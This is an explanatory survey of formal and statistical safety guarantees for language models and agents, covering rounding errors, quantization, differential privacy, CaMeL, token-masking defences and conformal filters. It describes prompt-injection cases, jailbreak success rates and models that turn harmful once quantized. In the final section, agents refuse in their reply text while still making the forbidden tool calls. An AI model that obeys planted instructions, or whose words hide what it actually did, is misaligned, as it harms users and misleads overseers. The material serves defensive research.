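*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines whether rounding also breaks a fast type of certificate for networks that nobody has tampered with. Let $m(x)$ be the margin by which the winning label's score beats another label's on input $x$. A Lipschitz constant $L$ is a limit on how fast this margin can change as the input changes. If $m(x)>L\varepsilon$ for every other label, then in real arithmetic no input change of size up to $\varepsilon$ can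 alter the winning label.

Murray tested a certifier whose code had passed formal verification. It issued false certificates for ordinary 32-bit networks, but the ones Murray found concerned changes of at most about two millionths, far too small to matter. At the usual distances, such as $\varepsilon=0.3$ for handwritten digits, a search found no image that refuted a test image's certificate.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled it in the next layer. This barely affects the network in real arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For a similarly altered photograph classifier, it refuted 370, or 7.9%. The certificates for the ordinary networks held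 up because the rounding errors were tiny, but the certifier never checked that they were.

The remedy is a stricter test,

$$m(x)>L\varepsilon+E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}},$$

where the two new terms are upper bounds on the rounding error at $x$ itself and at any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. For the digit network this costs almost nothing, since the share of certified images falls from 95.7% to 95.5%. For the photograph classifier it falls from 46.1% to 18.9%, or to 33.0% if the certifier may also use measurements from a 64-bit run.

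In float16, the new method certifies no images. The bounds become useless as the product of the number of terms in a sum and the relative error of one rounding approaches 1. For a layer with 4,096 inputs in bfloat16, that product is 16. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, which greatly reduces the rounding error of the sums. Murray leaves modelling such hardware to future work.

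In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) gave the network's program code to general-purpose software verifiers, which can catch errors that exist only in floating point. For example, $x/(1+|x|)$ never decreases as $x$ increases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at $x=15$ to 0.93749994 at $x=15.000003$.

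Eight tools each tried 912 problems, with 15 minutes per problem. On average, they answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. They solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but under 10% in every category of complete networks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, the best tool without errors in the main comparison, has not improved steadily since. Its 2024 version gave 162 correct answers, its 2025 version gave 231 with ten errors, and its 2026 version gave 114 with none.

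The largest network in this benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and Murray's largest has about 4.2 million weights. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 41,000 times larger than the first and 1,700 times larger than the second. According to Murray, Lipschitz certificates that assume real arithmetic already reach models with a billion parameters. But Murray's floating-point theory covers plain feed-forward networks, which lack a transformer's attention and residual connections (the steps that add each part's input to its output).

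### When the deployed weights are not the tested ones

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a coarser set of values. In a 4-bit copy, each group of weights shares a set of 16 possible values, and the copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit original. Most chat models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer. Because the copy has different weights, a proof or test of the original does not necessarily apply to it.

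*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, a standard measure of text quality stayed stable or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with the GPTQ method. The method mattered as much as the number of bits. When an AI judge counted refusals, the rate changed by up to 51 points in 4-bit copies made with GPTQ and up to 57 in those made with AWQ, but by less than 3 in copies that used the similarly small Q4_K_M format.

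Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found changes in opposite directions:

- When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 18.0% of cases and its 4-bit copy in 24.2%.
- The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.
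- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

To find the cause, Kaya changed the original weights in other ways. Shuffled rounding errors and random noise of the same size had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding errors reversed the effect, and scaling them changed the effect almost in proportion. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of errors. A theoretical bound based only on the size of the errors has to allow for the worst pattern, so it cannot be used to predict whether a given copy will refuse more or less.

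Individual replies are a poor guide to such effects. Quantizing to 8 bits did not significantly change the overall rate of harmful replies in any of the three models, yet the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. Results from different studies also conflict. An AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 percentage points less often in Kadadekar's tests, while Kaya's AWQ copy did not show the change found in the default 4-bit version. The studies used different prompts and software. Kaya also cites a 2025 audit of 66 quantized models by Kharinaev and colleagues, which found that no method was consistently the safest.

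Serving software can reduce numerical precision even if the weights stay the same. It caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and some systems quantize this cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Safety behaviour collapsed at 6 bits in a Qwen model but not until 2 bits in a Gemma model, and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the collapse.

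An attacker can also exploit quantization. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, in which a model behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantizes it. A certificate for the original weights would not protect that user.

### Do different prompts always leave different hidden states?

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from a prompt to the model's hidden state is almost surely injective. The hidden state here is the vector at the last position, which the model uses to predict the next token. If the map is injective, the hidden state contains all the information in the prompt.

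The proof treats the weights $\theta$ as real numbers. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$ with hidden states $r(s;\theta)$ and $r(s';\theta)$, consider

$$h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2 ,$$

which is zero exactly when the two states collide. The parts of the network are real-analytic functions, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights for which $h$ is not zero, so the second case applies. Random starting weights from a continuous distribution land in a set without volume with probability zero. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume into such a set, so training preserves the property. Since there are finitely many prompts within the context window, the result holds for all pairs at once.

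"Almost surely" means with probability one over a random draw of real-valued weights. A computer can store only finitely many weight settings, and a finite set has zero volume, so the theorem would still be true if every one of those settings had collisions. It therefore proves nothing directly about a stored model. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization among the ways to produce collisions.

Some different long prompts must produce the same hidden state when precision is finite. A hidden state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at a length of about 3,900 tokens, which is well within modern context windows. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses finite precision in a related argument to limit how many input sequences a transformer can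 tell apart when its inputs can be any vectors.

These collisions may be extremely hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts from web pages, books, code and similar sources, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, while a collision required a distance below 0.000001. They then extended each of the ten prompts with the closest states by every token in the vocabulary and again found no collisions, among about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B. Tests on models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights found none either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extended the search to 8-bit hidden states and also found none. The prompts came from ordinary text or small changes to it, so the tests don't rule out collisions that an attacker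 constructs.

Rounding affects the practical result less than the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the hidden state matches. It needs the states at every position, not just the last. It still works if the error in each state is less than half the smallest gap between the states that different candidates would produce. People can measure whether a real model meets this condition. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, and all 50 prompts of 10 tokens from each of two models with 4-bit weights. A company that stores hidden states is therefore in effect storing its users' text.

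The result suggests that if a monitor reading hidden states misses a harmful request, the information was probably in those states. This is less useful for safety monitoring than it sounds, because the monitor also has to extract the information in the time available. In the time-lock construction of Ball and colleagues, the prompt contains the whole harmful message, but a fast filter cannot extract it.

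## Which formal guarantees hold in deployed systems?

No chatbot comes with a proof that its answers are safe, and rounding is only one obstacle to producing one. The formal guarantees that hold for working language models cover narrower properties, such as how much one passage of training text can affect the weights, or which actions an incoming email can trigger.

### Differential privacy

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, including personal details. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $A$ of possible results,

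$$P(M(D)\in A)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in A)+\delta .$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can multiply the probability of a result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. With $\varepsilon=2$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so an attacker trying to tell which records were in the training data can detect at most 7.4% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. At a 10% false alarm rate, the limit is 74%, so $\varepsilon=2$ still allows attacks that do better than chance.

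Developers usually obtain the guarantee by changing the training step. For each example in a batch of size $B$, the software computes a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which that example would move the weights. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$, adds the gradients up and adds random noise:

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\text{Gaussian noise of scale }\sigma C\right).$$

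Clipping ensures that one example can change the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. An accounting program then totals the privacy loss over all the steps. The proof needs no assumption about what the network learns.

Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, in 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2.0$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for training over 100,000 steps with $\sigma=0.614$ and about 518,000 sequences per batch. Private training needs batches this large because every weight receives its own noise. The averaged gradient has a length of at most $C$. Averaged over a batch of this size, the noise across a billion weights has a length of about $0.04C$, but in a batch of 1,000 it would have a length of about $19C$.

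One test checked whether the model, given 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages, would produce the next 50. The test detected no memorization, even when near-copies were counted, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized some passages.

The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which need not correspond to a person or a document. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the blog post that announced the model, explains that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Long documents span several sequences, and the sampling could include one document up to seven times. For $k$ related sequences, the rule is to multiply $\varepsilon$ by $k$. If a passage appears in seven sequences, $\varepsilon$ rises from 2 to 14 and the permitted ratio of probabilities rises from 7.4 to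 1.2 million, which is hardly any protection.

The theorem also assumes Poisson sampling, in which each sequence enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) points out that leading implementations often shuffle the data instead, because this is more efficient, but report privacy figures as though they had used Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) found a substantial gap between the privacy guarantees of the two methods. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended this finding to training that passes through the data several times, and showed how to do Poisson sampling at scale. VaultGemma's developers adopted this approach, which pads batches that are too small and truncates those that are too large.

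Ordinary bugs can break the privacy guarantee too. Cebere and colleagues ran privacy software on pairs of datasets that differed in one record, with identical randomness, and compared the internal values. They found 13 violations of the stated guarantees in 12 open-source libraries. For example, if a library underestimates how much one record can change a quantity, it adds too little noise, and the theorem, though still correct, doesn't apply to the algorithm that ran.

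Training with differential privacy also makes a model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, while the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma's texts on AI topics averaged 43.2% for factual accuracy, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 also has a newer architecture and training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole difference. But some loss of knowledge follows from the guarantee itself. An ordinary model can memorize the birthday of someone who appears once in its training data, while a differentially private model has to guess or abstain.

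### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has planted there. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Training a model to ignore such text reduces the risk but guarantees nothing. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, instead restricts what the text can do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design:

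1. A planning model sees the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program.
2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and its permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

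Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. A planted message can't make the agent delete files, because the program is already written and has no such step, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that blocks recipients taken from untrusted text would stop this, but it would also block Bob's real address.

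*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first protection control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can follow only paths already in the program. This holds even if the quarantined model obeys the attacker completely, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

CaMeL came without a proof that its interpreter tracks labels correctly, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found ways for secrets to leak. In one, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program leaves the variable unchanged, so CaMeL keeps it labelled public. An email that the program sends only if "rich" is true reveals that the balance is high.

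Garby and colleagues built an interpreter without this flaw and proved its security in the proof checker Lean. In simplified form, they proved that if two runs differ only in their secret data, everything an outsider can observe has the same probabilities in both, apart from whether the program finishes. A corresponding result limits the influence of untrusted data on protected actions. The theorem covers every program in their language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools. A plan may also explicitly declare untrusted data trustworthy, which some tasks require.

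In the tests, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both in the same scenario. The user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No rule about the source of data can separate the attack from the request here, because the user told the agent to follow the instructions in the file.

CaMeL's protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes and increases the number of tokens it uses. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. In Garby and colleagues' tests on banking tasks, switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the completion rate, to 37.5%. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 17.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% succeeded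 against CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a defence without a formal guarantee, let 7.5% of the attacks through but completed 90% of tasks. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on a typical task.

CaMeL reduces task success less when agents use stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to every agent in a team that carries out industrial maintenance tasks. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

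The guarantee does not automatically extend from one agent to several. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system of three agents, all using CaMeL, in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider, and the messaging agent followed it because it treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

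Even a single agent depends on the quarantined model for its facts. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to write branches in advance for whatever the screen might show, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still display a fake cookie notice that led the agent down a branch already in the plan and on to a malicious site. Policies help little here because a click has no fixed meaning that code could check.

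### Erasing and masking tokens

Some defences certify that an attacker can't hide a harmful request by adding tokens to it. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects against added endings of up to $d$ tokens. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to $d$ tokens deleted, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker's ending has at most $d$ tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the method rejects the prompt whenever the filter recognizes that request as harmful.

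For $d=20$, this takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker may insert the 20 tokens anywhere, the software has to try every way of deleting up to 20 tokens, which for a 120-token prompt means more than $10^{22}$ versions. Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on different versions were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, because no deletion then recovers a text the filter is known to catch.

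Random masking can cover changes anywhere in the prompt at a lower cost. Suppose the software makes many copies of a prompt, keeps each token with probability $q$, masks the rest and lets the filter vote on the copies. If the attacker replaces $r$ tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability $(1-q)^r$, and such a copy carries no trace of the attack. The attack can therefore lower the share of copies that the filter flags by at most $1-(1-q)^r$. The majority verdict is safe if the original share was above

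$$\tfrac12+1-(1-q)^r .$$

To certify a request against ten replaced tokens at $q=0.05$, the filter must flag at least 90% of the copies, even though each copy of a 40-token request shows only about two tokens. Even a perfect filter could certify against at most 13 replacements at this setting, and many jailbreaks rewrite the whole prompt. Sampling a limited number of copies adds a small chance of error.

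SmoothLLM, a related method that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes random characters instead. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. This is plausible for gibberish strings that an algorithm has tuned precisely, but an attacker can break the assumption by writing a persuasive story, which still works with a few misspellings.

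### What a run of clean tests proves

Developers can also bound a failure rate by testing, using the same arithmetic as Cheng and colleagues' sampling method. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1% for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The tests have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 100 prompts repeated 30 times, they may contain little more information than 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%. Garby and colleagues allow for this. For one set of 141 runs without a successful attack, their confidence interval for the resistance rate extends down to 92.4%, because the runs came from only 47 combinations of task and attack. A developer who fixes a failure and repeats the same tests also loses the guarantee, because the system has been fitted to them.

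Peters-Gill and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with their multi-agent defence on 949 attacked tasks and found no successful injections, which puts the rate below about 0.4%. They also found none without any defence, so the test couldn't distinguish a system with a structural guarantee from one that merely resists the attacks in the benchmark. They warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

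Conformal methods use past examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a developer has 999 harmful answers and a program that gives each a risk score. The developer sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score and blocks every answer that scores at or above it. If a new harmful answer comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The filter misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest ten, so the miss rate is 1%, however bad the program is. A poor program blocks more harmless answers. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto applied the same idea to false statements. Their software removes the least certain claims from an answer until the rest are all correct with a chosen probability.

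The 1% miss rate is an average over all kinds of harmful answers. If 2% of them concern biological weapons, the filter could miss half of those and nothing else. The guarantee also assumes that future users resemble past ones, which nobody can enforce. If the new answers differ from the old ones by a total variation distance of 0.05, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points, the miss rate can rise from 1% to 6%. An adversary can do more damage than gradual change. Someone who tried 300 independent variants would have a 95% chance of getting at least one past the filter, and someone who learned from each attempt would need fewer.

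### Proofs about the network itself

Some researchers want to prove what the trained network itself does, without relying on external restrictions or a sample of its outputs. In 2024, Gross and colleagues produced such proofs for small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest number in a short list. One valid proof is to run the model on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and the count grows exponentially with list length.

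A compact proof replaces most of these runs with an explanation of the network. If the attention head gives most weight to the largest number, for example, the proof only has to bound how much the other numbers can change the result. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds on accuracy, but for proofs of the same length, a better understanding of the model gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small irregularities that the explanation left out. Their effects mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst case, in which they all add up. Frontier models have far more of these irregularities, and nobody has a complete explanation of any frontier model.

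*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating the network into a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and scores it by multiplying and adding numerical weights. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such machines and checking their properties.

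The translation first rewrites one attention layer as a recurrent network. Softmax attention is one sum divided by another, so the network can update both sums as it reads. Both sums depend on the last token's query, so a network reading from left to right needs a separate pair for every possible last token. The translation then builds a table of the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending. If the table has rank $r$, an automaton with $r$ states reproduces it exactly. Otherwise, the translation gives an approximation and a bound on its error.

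The table has a row for every string up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two tokens, it has 2.5 billion rows. The theorem covers a model with one attention layer. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not try the method on real transformers because it would take too much computation.

BarrierSteer has reached larger models, but with a weaker guarantee. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train a small network to compute a number $B(h)$ from a model's hidden state $h$, with positive values meant to indicate safety. When the value turns negative during generation, the software adjusts the hidden state. It picks the change $u$ that is closest to the model's own step and satisfies

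$$\nabla B(h)\cdot u+\alpha B(h)\ge0 .$$

This condition comes from control theory, where engineers use it to keep robots out of dangerous positions. Tran and colleagues prove that a state inside the safe region stays there and a state outside moves towards it, if a simple local approximation describes how hidden states change from token to token. At the main setting, $\alpha=0.01$, the theorem guarantees only that an unsafe state covers about 1% of its remaining distance to the boundary with each token. At that rate it could take 69 tokens to get halfway, so the model could produce a long stretch of harmful text while the guarantee still holds.

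The measured effect is much larger than that. On four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the average success rate of nine known attacks fell from as high as 51%, in Ministral-8B, to between 0% and 1.3%. The training data for $B$ included these nine kinds of attack, though with different harmful requests. An attack that adapts to the defence and was not in the training data still succeeded in 20% of cases on Ministral-8B and 53% on Gemma-2-9B. The models mostly kept their abilities, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on arithmetic word problems fell from 25% to 13%. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to hidden states, depends on how well $B$ captures safety, and is not a strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

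### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A system can satisfy a stated safety property exactly and still cause the harm the property was meant to prevent. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (February 2026) tested six models as agents with simulated tools in areas such as medicine, finance and law. They asked for forbidden actions, such as retrieving confidential patient records, often using a jailbreak, and scored each model's final reply separately from its tool calls.

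| Model | Made a forbidden call | Refused in text but made the call | The same, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 7% | 4% |

The first two columns come from tests with a neutral system prompt. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 cases, and in 211 of these (79%) it had also attempted the forbidden call. Safety instructions reduced the problem, but 219 such cases remained across the six models, out of about 4,500. Some may be late refusals, in which the model fetched the data and then declined to reveal it. The call still matters if the tool sends money or deletes a file. All six models are about a year old, so rates for current models may differ. But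 a test or proof that covered only the final text would have passed all of these cases.

Cartagena and Teixeira also put software between the models and their tools to block forbidden calls, which didn't require the models to behave differently. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, although the test could have missed a drop of less than about ten percentage points. Leaks of personal data into the text fell by 6 to 31 points.

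Differential privacy and CaMeL-style designs both use ordinary code to enforce a property that a program can check without judging whether a text is harmful, such as the length of a gradient or the source of an email address. Their proofs hold however the network behaves, so they still apply after retraining or to a larger model. The developer controls most of the assumptions and can audit them, as the work on batch sampling and on leaks in CaMeL shows. By contrast, the guarantees of Erase-and-check and BarrierSteer depend on a learned classifier judging harm correctly, and statistical bounds depend on future users resembling past ones.

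Code can enforce only narrow properties in this way. A model trained with differential privacy can still explain how to make a weapon if the facts appear in thousands of documents, and a CaMeL agent will carry out a harmful plan if its own user asks for one and the planning model generates it.
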